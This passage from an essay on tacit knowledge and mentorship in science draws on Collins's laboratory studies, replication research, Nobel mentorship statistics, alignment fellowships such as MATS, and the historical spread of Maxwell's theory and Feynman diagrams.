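Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can get from another by personal contact. One of these, concealed knowledge, is what people keep to themselves or what journals have no room for. For example, the Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for trial runs, which left time for more of them. Few authors would report the vacuum they used for trial runs.

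"Mismatched salience" occurs when two people pay attention to different things, so neither thinks to bring up a detail that one of them needs. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used longer ones, like those planned for the full-sized detectors. The Moscow group had published a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic. A reader used to ignoring lengths in circuit diagrams might well ignore the length of the thread too.

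Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that people have to get by seeing, touching or having someone point. The Russians had written that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but words can't specify exactly how much to use. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow physicist learned to judge the amount by looking at the band of grease a thread left behind. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began noting in the laboratory book whose grease was on each thread.

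Unrecognised knowledge passes on when a visitor copies a habit that neither the visitor nor the host knows is important. People who copied early TEA lasers used short leads before they knew that inductance mattered, and their lasers still worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this wasn't knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the leads. That may be right about the word "knowledge", but the visitors still picked up a habit that mattered.

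Collins calls the last kind "uncognized" or "uncognizable". It covers abilities that people use without knowing how they do it, such as speaking their native language in well-formed phrases. He thinks no knowledge of this kind passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared a scientific language. The other kinds overlap, and he puts the greasing of the thread under three of them.

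### Trusting a result before seeing it

The Glasgow group came to believe the Russian figures after only a few days in Moscow, a year before seeing a high value for themselves. They kept believing them despite a severe setback. After his first visit, Checkhov left them a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a Q of more than 10⁸. They tried 20 suspensions over three weeks and got no higher than about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

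Collins remarks that people would take a sequence like this almost as disproof of a paranormal effect. He put this to the group's leader, who said he still hadn't doubted Checkhov. After a week of working with Checkhov, it was clear to the leader that "everything he said would turn out to be right".

They had some good reasons. They had repeatedly seen Checkhov predict correctly that a change would make the measurement worse. The claim broke no known law of physics, and mistakes in this experiment nearly always make Q too low. But the leader also said that they had hardly needed words because they were thinking the same way, and two people can feel that way about a wrong idea.

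Trust also made success more likely. Another physicist told Collins that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to line up that nobody building one would believe it could work unless they already knew it could. If the Glasgow group had trusted the Moscow group less, it might have given up after the twentieth suspension.

So contact passes on confidence as well as skill, and people can gain the confidence first. Someone who visits a researcher to find out whether they have understood an idea may come home surer of the idea and of their own grasp of it, whether or not either has improved. In Glasgow, measuring the crystal eventually settled the matter. Where no such test is available, visitors can at least list which of their host's predictions they saw come true, and keep that list separate from what they only came to believe.

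### When the right result is in dispute

In 1972 Collins drove 7,000 miles around North America visiting laboratories. He planned to study gravitational-wave physicists in the same way as the laser builders, but near the end of the trip he realised that he couldn't. He couldn't tell which physicists had a working detector, because they disagreed about that themselves. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had claimed to detect gravitational waves, and others disputed it.

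Collins called this problem the "experimenters' regress". To find out whether a detector works, physicists need to check whether it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and they need a working detector to find that out. If a second group sees nothing, Weber can say that its detector is poor, and the group can say the same of his.

The sapphire physicists mostly escaped this, because a high value was hard to get by accident. In Weber's case, physicists had to agree on other grounds, namely his mistakes in statistics and data handling. Collins describes the outcome as closer to a social agreement than to a transfer of information, and some scientists and philosophers attacked his work for undermining science. But others can check a statistical mistake, so such an agreement need not be arbitrary.

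Readers of a disputed argument can get caught in a similar circle. Suppose one side in the abc dispute believes a reader has understood Mochizuki's proof only if they accept it, while the other believes a reader has understood it only if they see the gap. Adding more readers won't help, since each side will dismiss those who disagree. A check that both sides accept beforehand, such as a complete Lean proof of the disputed step, could break the circle.

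### Replication in psychology

Psychologists have tried to break it by agreeing in advance on what will count as success. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 attempts to repeat well-known studies, all funded by a Dutch programme. They interviewed the 16 lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, and watched the work on six experiments.

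Many of the replicators had expected to follow a recipe. One said the job left no room for creativity, but then found the original instructions so unclear that they seemed different at every reading. Another praised the detail in the paper she was replicating, but added that her team could not have reproduced the analysis without talking to the paper's authors.

In one study the experimenter had to put participants under stress by being strict and cold, a skill that a new assistant learned by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants so that they knew how it felt.

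The replicators tried to spare later researchers this trouble by publishing every protocol, photograph and decision. But a laboratory manager who worked from such protocols still had to video-call their writers to clear up some questions. One researcher asks students to repeat her earlier studies, and they usually can't.

The teams registered their plans before collecting data to avoid arguing about the outcome afterwards. In one original study, 98% of participants had behaved as predicted, and the new team had to decide the lowest figure that would still count as a success. One member proposed 75% and another 50%. They chose 75% largely because they thought reviewers would prefer it.

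This moved the argument to an earlier stage but did not always end it. In a study run at several laboratories, the results met the registered criteria at most sites but not all. Some of the team decided that the criteria had been too strict and that the effect had appeared everywhere. Another member insisted on keeping to the registered criteria. They agreed about the data but argued at length over how to describe it. A failed replication did not usually change anyone's view of the theory either. One researcher remained sure that the effect existed and said only that "we cannot show it in the lab".

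Brenninkmeijer and colleagues chose the interview material that bore most closely on Collins's ideas, so their study shows that these problems still occur, but not how common they are. They also found a benefit Collins hadn't emphasised. Several replicators said the work had changed how they read. One of them said they could no longer read an article without noticing how much information was missing.

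### Does any of this apply to theory?

Many alignment ideas are arguments, so there is no device that starts working once someone understands them. Collins argued in his laser study that all knowledge, "however pure", is partly tacit. His example is the letter x in algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and on Tuesday as on Monday. They also have to know that a capital X may mean something else, and that x can be a different number in the next problem. Nobody could list all these rules. A pupil might remember the week a teacher taught them to solve equations, but not the week they learned to use symbols.

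Collins had chosen experimenters because their tacit knowledge is easier to see, and said that he didn't know how to study theorists directly. In surveys, theorists hadn't reported learning much outside formal channels. Collins replied that people can be unaware of an important source of their knowledge. That is true, but he still had only an argument about theorists, with no direct evidence.

Everyone who opens a mathematics paper already knows how to use x, so this kind of tacit knowledge can't explain why a good mathematician fails to follow a particular proof. Mismatched salience is a more likely cause. Wentworth's reviewers learned from a written comment how provisional he considered his theorems, so in theoretical work a frank written exchange may sometimes replace a visit. In other cases theorists have relied heavily on personal contact, as physicists did in the early spread of Feynman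 diagrams, a pictorial way of organising calculations about particles.

Zariski's training with the Italian geometers gave him real skill, but also confidence in proofs that turned out to be weak. A laser builder who picks up a bad habit soon finds out because the laser doesn't work, but a theorist may not find out for years.

### What better writing could fix

Collins's definition of tacit knowledge covers knowledge that people haven't written down as well as knowledge that they can't. Sceptics suspect that much of it could be written down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) wrote *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a "skeptical economist's guide" to the term, which they thought economists needed to use more precisely.

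Collins later drew a similar distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separating "relational" tacit knowledge, which people could describe if they made the effort, from the "somatic" kind, such as balancing on a bicycle, and the "collective" kind, which people get only by living in a society. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, objects that the evidence for the collective kind shows people interacting, but doesn't show that a group knows anything as a group. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on the relational kind, which Collins found less theoretically interesting. It is the most useful kind for a reader stuck on a paper to know about, because somebody could explain what the paper leaves out.

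Most of the five kinds that Collins found in the laboratory look at least partly fixable.

| Kind | What an author could do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Publish the details in an appendix | Anything the author wants to keep secret |
| Mismatched salience | Watch outsiders try, and write down where they go wrong | Mistakes that those outsiders didn't make |
| Ostensive | Add photographs or video | Touch, and someone to correct the learner |
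| Unrecognised | Record everything, including details that seem unimportant | Details that nobody thought to record |
| Uncognizable | Very little | Nearly all of it |

More careful writing would help most with the first two. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and Rietzschel point out in *Informal Laboratory Practices in Psychology* that method sections in psychology vary a good deal in how much they specify, which can make studies hard to repeat. A sentence under the Moscow group's drawing saying that the thread really was that short might have saved the Glasgow group many runs.

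Unrecognised knowledge is harder to pass on, because an author can't explain the importance of something they haven't noticed. But a complete enough record can include it anyway. By 1974 one article on the TEA laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, so a builder who copied all of that could get the right dimensions without knowing which ones mattered. An American group building from this article still telephoned its authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Published code can also pass on unrecognised knowledge about a neural network experiment, since it contains every setting the author typed in.

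People who write distillations can end up like those who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser. A distiller who has read about an idea but never used it may pass on every statement correctly and still leave out what made the idea work. Asking the distiller to solve a problem with the idea first would be an easy precaution.

Collins proposed that experimenters report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and a new sample now takes about seven two-hour runs. Someone who thought that cycling took a minute to learn would fall off a few times and decide that nobody could ride a bicycle. A reader who knew about the 165 runs wouldn't give up after 20. Someone publishing a theoretical idea could likewise report that it took, say, four months and a dozen wrong versions. Readers still confused after a week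 would then know that this was normal, and those who thought they had understood it in an afternoon would have a reason to check.

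## What mentors correct, and when their judgement is reliable

A mentor can point out a reader's own mistake, which a published record of failed attempts can't do, though it can show that confusion is normal. In an apprenticeship, the learner tries a piece of real work, the mentor finds something wrong with it, and the learner tries again.

Suppose a student has read about probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. She trains one to detect when a language model is saying something false, and it gets 96% of new statements right. Her mentor reads twenty of the statements and sees that most of the false ones contain the word "not", so the probe may only be detecting negation. She rewrites the statements so that "not" is equally common in true and false ones, and accuracy falls to 58%. Next she trains forty probes and reports the one with the best test score.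 Her mentor points out that the best of forty will look good partly by luck, and asks her to test that probe on statements she hasn't used yet.

This student could have defined a confound correctly before she started. Reading hadn't shown her that she would miss one in her own experiment, because a reader only follows choices of question, data and comparison that someone else has made. When she makes those choices herself, a mentor who knows what a careful experiment includes can see what she left out. The mentor can also see from her work which points she thinks are important, since a student may understand every claim in a paper and then spend three weeks on a minor one.

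Real work sometimes exposes a misreading that doesn't show in a paraphrase. A reader who mistakes the orthogonality thesis for a forecast might write a summary that sounds fine, then propose to test the thesis by measuring the goals of fifty trained models. A mentor who knows the thesis would see from the proposal that the reader had misunderstood it.

The mentor has to look at the work itself, though. If the student had shown only the 96% in a half-hour meeting, her mentor would have had little chance of finding the problem. The loop also tests only the ideas that the work depends on, so a student can finish a good project on probes while badly misunderstanding the argument for why they are needed.

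### Do good mentors produce good scientists?

People who trained with better scientists do better themselves on average, as we would expect if mentors pass on something valuable. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of American Nobel laureates who won between 1907 and 1972 for her book *Scientific Elite* (1977), and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of the 92 who had done their prizewinning research in the country, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdocs or junior collaborators. Many said that the style of thinking and the standard for good work they had picked up mattered more than the facts they had learned.

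A more recent analysis in Nature, described in Hoel's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* (2024), connected 702 of 736 laureates in a single academic family. A great many ordinary scientists must belong to the same family, because someone with two mentors, each of whom had two, and so on, has up to 1,024 academic ancestors ten generations back. The figure would mean more if we could compare it with the share of non-winners who belong to the family. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* (2026) cites a network analysis that found significantly more laureates than expected among laureates' academic ancestors and mentees.

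Selection alone could explain why students from famous laboratories win more prizes. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, discuss Zuckerman's account of how masters and apprentices choose each other, which she called "bilateral associative selection". Suppose mentors teach nothing useful, and exceptional students have a 20% chance of winning a prize while everyone else has a 1% chance. If half the students in famous laboratories are exceptional, compared with 5% elsewhere, then 10.5% of students in famous laboratories will win prizes, compared with about 2% of other students. With these invented numbers, students from famous laboratories are about five times as likely to win a prize, even though their training has no effect.

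#### Comparing mentors who looked alike

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to remove this kind of selection. They had records on 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who would later win a prize with others who had been similar until then on 11 attributes, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. The future prizewinners' protégés had all graduated before the prize, so they couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it.

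The table gives the protégés' advantage, first in the raw comparison and then after a regression that also controlled for factors such as the protégé's own citations. The intervals come from the standard errors Ma and colleagues report.

| What the protégé achieved | Raw ratio | Odds ratio after controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
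| Did both and was among the top 25% most cited in their field | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no advantage, so the evidence is fairly strong for prizes and only just significant for the other two. The paper's abstract puts the advantage at two to four times, and *Mentorship, memory, and honor* repeats this range, but the estimates after controls are mostly below it. These estimates may be too low, because a good mentor could help a protégé write papers that people cite and so win prizes, and the regression removes that part of the benefit.

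Matching removes only the differences that somebody recorded. Students hear from each other which laboratory has exciting ideas, and mentors learn things in interviews that databases don't contain. Ma and colleagues looked for signs that the future prizewinners had attracted abler students. The two groups of protégés got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and IQ data on a sample of them showed no significant difference. For about ten years after graduating, the other mentors' protégés had more citations, 37 a year compared with 28. These results are evidence against a simple difference in ability, but the future prizewinners may still have attracted people who preferred slower and riskier problems. A prizewinner can also nominate a former student for a prize, which has nothing to do with what the student learned.

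The protégés who did best worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mentors had passed on tacit skills, such as how to choose a problem, which the protégés could apply to new subjects, but the study didn't measure any such skill.

#### Learning from two mentors

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly neuroscientists, who had trained with one mentor for a doctorate and another as a postdoc. It estimated how similar two people's research was by comparing the words in their abstracts, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees were more likely to go on to train someone themselves if their two mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled both.

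The success of the postdoctoral mentor mattered too. For each extra person that this mentor trained per decade, the trainee's odds of continuing in academia rose by 8.9%. Liénard and colleagues added terms to their model to test whether ambitious trainees were helped simply by moving to a more successful mentor or into a busier subfield, and neither term had a significant effect. But more able people might still be better both at combining two mentors' ideas and at getting jobs.

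Having mentors with dissimilar expertise can make a student's success less predictable. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, analysed the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several PhD supervisors did better than those with one. Those whose supervisors had more varied expertise were more likely to have many students of their own, but also more likely to have none.

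All these studies measure careers, which are an indirect sign of understanding at best. In Liénard and colleagues' data, 60% of the trainees never trained anyone, and some of them presumably understood everything their mentors taught them and left for industry. Similar abstracts don't show understanding either, since a trainee can pick up a mentor's vocabulary without the ideas. Judging from these studies, good mentors probably pass on something useful, but a student also needs to know which of a mentor's corrections to believe.

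### When to trust a mentor's intuition

Mentors often can't say why something looks wrong to them. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when such judgements deserve trust. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his studying people's mistakes. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Both thought of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned before. So there are two conditions:

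1. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues.
2. The person has to have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses who care for newborn babies can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had used. Some of the signs weren't in the medical literature yet, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. People who predict share prices or distant political events don't meet the first condition, however long they practise. In one 15-year study, experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

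Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor was known for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein say that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when they have little of it and it isn't very good.

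Expertise in one task also doesn't carry over to the next. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. So a student can't decide once and for all whether to trust a mentor. The table applies the two conditions to some things an alignment mentor might say.

| What the mentor says | Are there reliable cues? | When does the mentor learn whether they were right? |
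|---|---|---|
| "That accuracy is too high. Look for a bug." | Yes, because the same mistakes keep turning up | Usually within days |
| "This proof will break at the third step." | Yes, for someone who has seen many proofs fail | When somebody writes the step out |
| "You'll have a clear result in three months." | Some | After months, and only a few times a year |
| "You've misread that researcher's idea." | Yes, if the researcher has corrected the mentor before | Often never |
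| "This approach will align far more capable systems." | Nobody knows | Not until such systems exist |

An experienced mentor may have seen a hundred suspiciously good results and found out what caused most of them. If this mentor suspects a bug but can't say why, it is worth spending a day looking for one. The same mentor has never seen anyone align a system far more capable than people. Their opinion about that may still be right, but a student should judge it by the argument for it, and shouldn't defer to the mentor's intuition if the argument is unconvincing.

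The fourth row is awkward because it is about understanding itself. A mentor can misread someone else's idea for ten years if nobody tells them, and pass the misreading on to every student. Familiarity with the idea would make them more confident that their reading is right.

Some feedback in alignment may resemble the typhoid doctor's. Suppose an influential researcher feels an approach is promising and recommends it to students and funders. More people then work on it and publish papers, and its growth seems to confirm the researcher's judgement. But the recommendation might have produced that growth even if the approach can't work.

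Reliable cues can also go out of date. Someone who learned what bugs look like in small networks may misjudge a much larger one, as Collins misjudged the question about underground detectors after the physicists had moved on. But Kahneman and Klein note that people in professions with standard methods and clear feedback tend to know where their competence ends. A structural engineer, for example, will send a client to someone who works with different materials. A mentor who often says "I don't know, ask someone else" is probably more reliable on the questions they do answer.

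Students can also ask mentors about a specific case, the method that worked with the nurses. A mentor will probably reveal more if asked "When did you last see a graph like this, and what was causing it?" than if asked "How can you tell?"

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

When a mentor gets little feedback from the world, other researchers might provide it by arguing, but they may be reluctant to argue with someone eminent. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies this using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

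They used a program that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active. They compared each one with similar subfields around eminent scientists who hadn't died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within about five years, the increase made up for the decrease.

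The extra papers came mostly from people who had worked on other subjects, and hardly at all from the dead scientist's established competitors. Many of the papers cited no earlier work from the subfield. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine, while the number of little-cited papers they published barely changed.

The leading scientists probably hadn't been blocking rivals' grants and papers, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main US funding panels and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly kept away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited scientists, and under 4% in the others. Surviving collaborators may also have kept outsiders away, since newcomers were scarcer where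 those collaborators sat on funding panels.

The study suggests that a leading scientist's ideas can get less scrutiny than they otherwise would, even if the scientist does nothing to prevent it. It doesn't show that those ideas were wrong, since the newcomers didn't generally overturn what the dead scientist had believed. Still, a student who hears no objections to a famous mentor's idea shouldn't conclude that everyone has examined it and agreed.

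Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that work differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Much alignment theory also comes from very small teams. Alignment forums do contain plenty of criticism, and some people complain that criticizing someone else's framework earns more attention there than offering a new one. But outsiders who stay away don't leave comments, so lively argument among insiders is weak evidence that nobody has been put off.

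### Mentoring in alignment

Many newcomers to alignment now meet a mentor through a short fellowship. The best-known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which places early-career researchers with established ones for about three months, often with an extension. By late 2025 more than 400 people had taken part. For summer 2026 MATS advertised its largest group so far, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. LASR Labs, Pivotal and several other organisations run similar fellowships, which typically last eight to twelve weeks.

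MATS evaluates itself largely by surveying fellows and mentors and tracking what fellows do afterwards. By its own count in 2025, about 80% of those who finished before that year were still working on AI safety. Selection could explain much of this figure, because the programme accepts only a small fraction of applicants, most of whom already wanted such a career. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. Even then, a job in AI safety is weak evidence that someone has understood a particular idea.

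Someone who had talked one to one with about 75 fellows from five other programmes suspected that a large fraction couldn't explain from scratch why AI might be dangerous. This was an impression from informal conversations, mostly with people working on governance. The reasons suggested for it are plausible. A fellow has about ten weeks and a mentor with an agenda, and strongly wants to leave with a paper, so spending three of those weeks on whether the agenda makes sense looks like a poor use of time. The most confused fellows may also be the least willing to say so, because they worry it would show they don't belong.

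Others expect researchers to gain understanding by doing the research, without setting aside time for reflection. The correction loop gives some reason to agree when a project relies on the ideas in question. It gives less reason to expect that a fellow who debugs probes all summer will discover they have misunderstood the case for studying deception.

#### Acquiring research taste

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored many MATS fellows, published advice in 2025 on "research taste". He uses the term for the judgement behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as which experiment to run next or whether to investigate an odd result. People often use it more narrowly, for skill at choosing problems.

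He compares learning taste to training a neural network, since both need examples with feedback. Feedback on a decision about an experiment may come the same afternoon, while feedback on a choice of problem may take months. In a twelve-week fellowship, someone could get feedback on sixty daily decisions about experiments but only one choice of problem, so they may well learn to debug experiments long before they learn to choose problems.

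Nanda's remedy is to use the mentor as a quicker source of feedback. Before a meeting, the student decides what they would do and predicts what the mentor will say. If the prediction is wrong, they ask why. Committing to an answer first makes it harder for the student to agree without thinking, and it can reveal a difference between their views that neither had noticed.

A student who practises predicting their mentor's advice finds out only whether they matched the mentor's opinion. When the question is whether there is a bug, the mentor is usually right, and the student can confirm it by finding the bug. When the question is which approach will work on future systems, the student quickly learns whether they agree with the mentor, but not whether either of them is right. After a year, they may predict the mentor almost perfectly and feel that they have learned to judge research directions.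 They could reduce this risk by recording separately how often they predicted the mentor's advice and how often that advice turned out to be right.

### Mentors who reject each other's approaches

In some parts of alignment, researchers think that most of their colleagues are taking the wrong approach to the problem, including colleagues with similar starting assumptions. This makes corrections hard to interpret. If a mentor writes "this is confused" beside a student's account of a rival approach, the student may have misunderstood the approach, or may have accurately described an approach that the mentor thinks is confused.

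The student can ask the mentor to mark sentences that misstate the idea separately from sentences that state it correctly but are false. It also helps to give the same draft to a second mentor who takes the opposite view, before either mentor sees the other's comments.

Suppose a student claims in a draft to have used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for deception in a language model. One mentor works on sparse autoencoders and the other thinks they are hopeless. If both ask whether the feature is also active when a character in a story lies, the student has probably left out a check that any careful researcher would include. If only the sceptic asks for a comparison with an untrained network, the student can ask the first mentor about it. The first mentor may agree at once and admit to having overlooked it. If the first mentor instead gives a reason for refusing, the student has found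 a real disagreement and can ask what evidence would settle it. With only one of these mentors, the student would have seen all these comments as the same kind of correction.

Two sets of corrections also allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes neither mentor found. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If one mentor finds a mistakes, the other finds b, and they have m in common, the estimated total is

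N ≈ ab / m

Suppose the first mentor finds eight mistakes and the second finds six, four of which the first also found. The second mentor caught half of the first mentor's eight. If the second mentor catches about half of all mistakes, then those six are about half of the total, which is therefore about twelve. Together the mentors have found ten, so there are about two that neither has found.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally easy to spot and that the mentors find them independently. Mentors from the same group tend to notice the same things, so they will mark more of the same mistakes and the estimate will be too low. Mentors who disagree about the whole approach are probably more independent. But if both learned the rival idea from the same misleading summary, neither will mark a mistake that comes from it, and the student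 will have no sign of the mistake.

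## How earlier fields acquired interpreters, exercises and textbooks

One flawed summary can mislead everyone who learns from it, but without any summaries each reader has to work through the original alone. Physicists were in that position after James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1873, and again after Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948. Both times, other people spent years producing the explanations, exercises and textbooks that later students relied on.

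### Maxwell's unfinished book

Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* fills two volumes and about 900 pages. As Hunt (1991) points out in *The Maxwellians*, it doesn't contain the four equations that physicists now call Maxwell's, or anything on how to produce or detect electromagnetic waves. Maxwell died in 1879, a quarter of the way through revising it, so readers could no longer ask him whether they had understood it. By then he had convinced only a few people in Britain and nobody on the Continent.

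Cambridge students encountered the book through the Mathematical Tripos, an examination lasting several days in which they solved as many hard problems as they could in the time allowed. Newspapers printed the results in order of rank. Most students hired a private coach, and the most successful, Edward Routh, taught from morning to night for about thirty years.

Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, gave an example of the coaches' problems in a lecture. Finding the period of a simple pendulum was a warm-up. A harder problem was to describe the pendulum's motion when the string keeps lengthening and shortening as it swings. The usual formula no longer applies, and at some rhythms the swings keep growing. Kaiser had spent more than six months on equations of this kind for his doctorate before he learned from the historian Andrew Warwick that they had been undergraduate homework in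 1897.

Warwick's *Masters of Theory* (2003) has a chapter on how Cambridge made sense of Maxwell's *Treatise*. Garber (2004), reviewing the book, says Cambridge mathematicians took about a decade to understand Maxwell's ideas well enough to teach them and set questions on them. The *Treatise* was hard to teach because its parts didn't quite fit together. People studied and developed it in the coaching rooms, at W. D. Niven's lectures at Trinity College, and at the Cavendish Laboratory, according to Physics World's *How Cambridge grew mathematically* (2004).

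The examination also spread new results. *Wranglers and Physicists*, in the London Review of Books, notes that an examiner of Maxwell's stature could reasonably announce a result by asking candidates to prove it, since the people who cared most about the questions were future scholars and coaches. Warwick argues that this training produced researchers who shared problems, standards and methods, which is much of what Kuhn thought a young field lacks. But they had in effect learned one reading of Maxwell, mostly the parts their teachers could turn into problems.

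Doing well at the problems didn't make someone a researcher either. SIAM News' *The Tripos in a Century of Mathematical Physics at Cambridge University* (2004) says that many of the students who came top later contributed little or nothing to research, although all the major Cambridge researchers had ranked high.

#### The Maxwellians

George Francis FitzGerald in Dublin, Oliver Lodge in Liverpool, and Oliver Heaviside in London and later Devon reworked the theory without a syllabus. They kept in touch mostly by letter, and hundreds of the letters survive. Heaviside was a recluse who depended on letters and publications for most of his contact with the outside world.

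Heaviside found that he could replace Maxwell's long list of equations with four short ones. In modern symbols, they are

∇·D = ρ
∇·B = 0
∇×E = −∂B/∂t
∇×H = J + ∂D/∂t

According to the first equation, lines of electric displacement, D, begin and end on electric charge, ρ. According to the last, a magnetic field circulates around an ordinary current, J, and also around a changing displacement. Maxwell added that second source of magnetism, and light waves depend on it.

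Heaviside told FitzGerald in 1895 that "Maxwell was only 1/2 Maxwellian". Hunt thinks this is common in science, where a theory may look very different by the time it circulates widely. A reader who checks their understanding against a textbook is therefore comparing it with the later version.

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s, and his experiments did more than anything else to convince physicists on the Continent of Maxwell's theory. He wrote in the introduction to *Electric Waves* that he had not always been certain he grasped the physical meaning of Maxwell's statements, so in his experiments he had followed Hermann von Helmholtz's account instead. When he tried to say what Maxwell's theory was, the best answer he could give was Maxwell's equations.

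#### What they meant by charge

Physicists today think of electric charge as a fixed property of particles such as electrons. Maxwell and his followers thought that charge was a by-product of strain in the ether, an elastic medium they believed filled all space, and that it could therefore appear and disappear.

Kaiser explains this with two metal plates and two different materials filling the gap between them. A voltage across the plates strains the ether in both materials. Each material relaxes at its own rate, with a characteristic time τ = ε/σ, where ε measures how readily the material stores strain and σ how readily it conducts. If a steady current of density j flows from the first material into the second, the charge on each unit of area where they meet is

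j(τ₂ − τ₁)

A Maxwellian explains the charge at the boundary by saying that the two materials relax at different rates, while a modern physicist says that electrons have piled up or thinned out there. Both get the same number, so an examiner who asked only for the amount of charge would give both full marks.

Physicists found it harder to agree about moving charges. In 1881 J. J. Thomson, who had come second in the Tripos the year before, calculated the magnetic effect of a charged sphere moving through the ether. He counted the changing electric displacement around the sphere as a source of magnetism, but not the moving charge itself. FitzGerald pointed out that this broke Maxwell's rule that all currents flow in closed loops. The loops close only if the moving charge is also treated as a current.

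In Heaviside's notation anyone can check this in two lines. The divergence of a curl is always zero, so the fourth equation implies

∇·(J + ∂D/∂t) = 0

Without J, the first equation turns this into ∂ρ/∂t = 0, which means the charge at every point never changes. That can't be true if the sphere is moving.

Thomson had received some of the best training available in Maxwell's theory. His mistake came to light because he applied the theory to a case Maxwell hadn't worked out and published the calculation where someone trained elsewhere could read it. More coaching on the old problems might not have revealed the mistake.

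### Feynman's diagrams

Feynman, unlike Maxwell, could explain his idea in person, but at first that hardly helped. Practically nobody could follow him when he presented his diagrams to leading physicists at a meeting in the Pocono Mountains in spring 1948.

Feynman diagrams help physicists calculate how electrons and light affect each other. Lines stand for particles, and points where lines meet stand for interactions. Each diagram represents one term in a long sum. Adding another pair of meeting points makes a term very roughly 137 times smaller, so physicists can get a good answer from the simplest few diagrams.

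#### Dyson's commentary

Freeman Dyson, a graduate student at Cornell, drove with Feynman from Ohio to Albuquerque that summer. He also studied Julian Schwinger's rival method, which was more orthodox and much more laborious. In two papers in 1949, Dyson showed that the two methods were equivalent and gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into formulas. The first paper came out several months before Feynman's own account of the diagrams, so many readers saw Dyson's explanation before Feynman's.

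Even after the rules for Feynman diagrams were published, physicists mostly learned to use them from one another, and there was no textbook until 1955. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, 37% of the people who first used the diagrams in Physical Review articles between 1949 and 1954 were graduate students and 45% were postdocs. Nearly all the rest had finished their doctorates less than seven years earlier.

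Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he taught the diagrams to other young theorists. They then took jobs elsewhere and taught the method to their own students. Whole departments that had no contact with this network didn't use the diagrams, even years after the rules had appeared. Some of their physicists may have understood the papers and preferred other methods, so this doesn't show that they couldn't learn the diagrams by reading.

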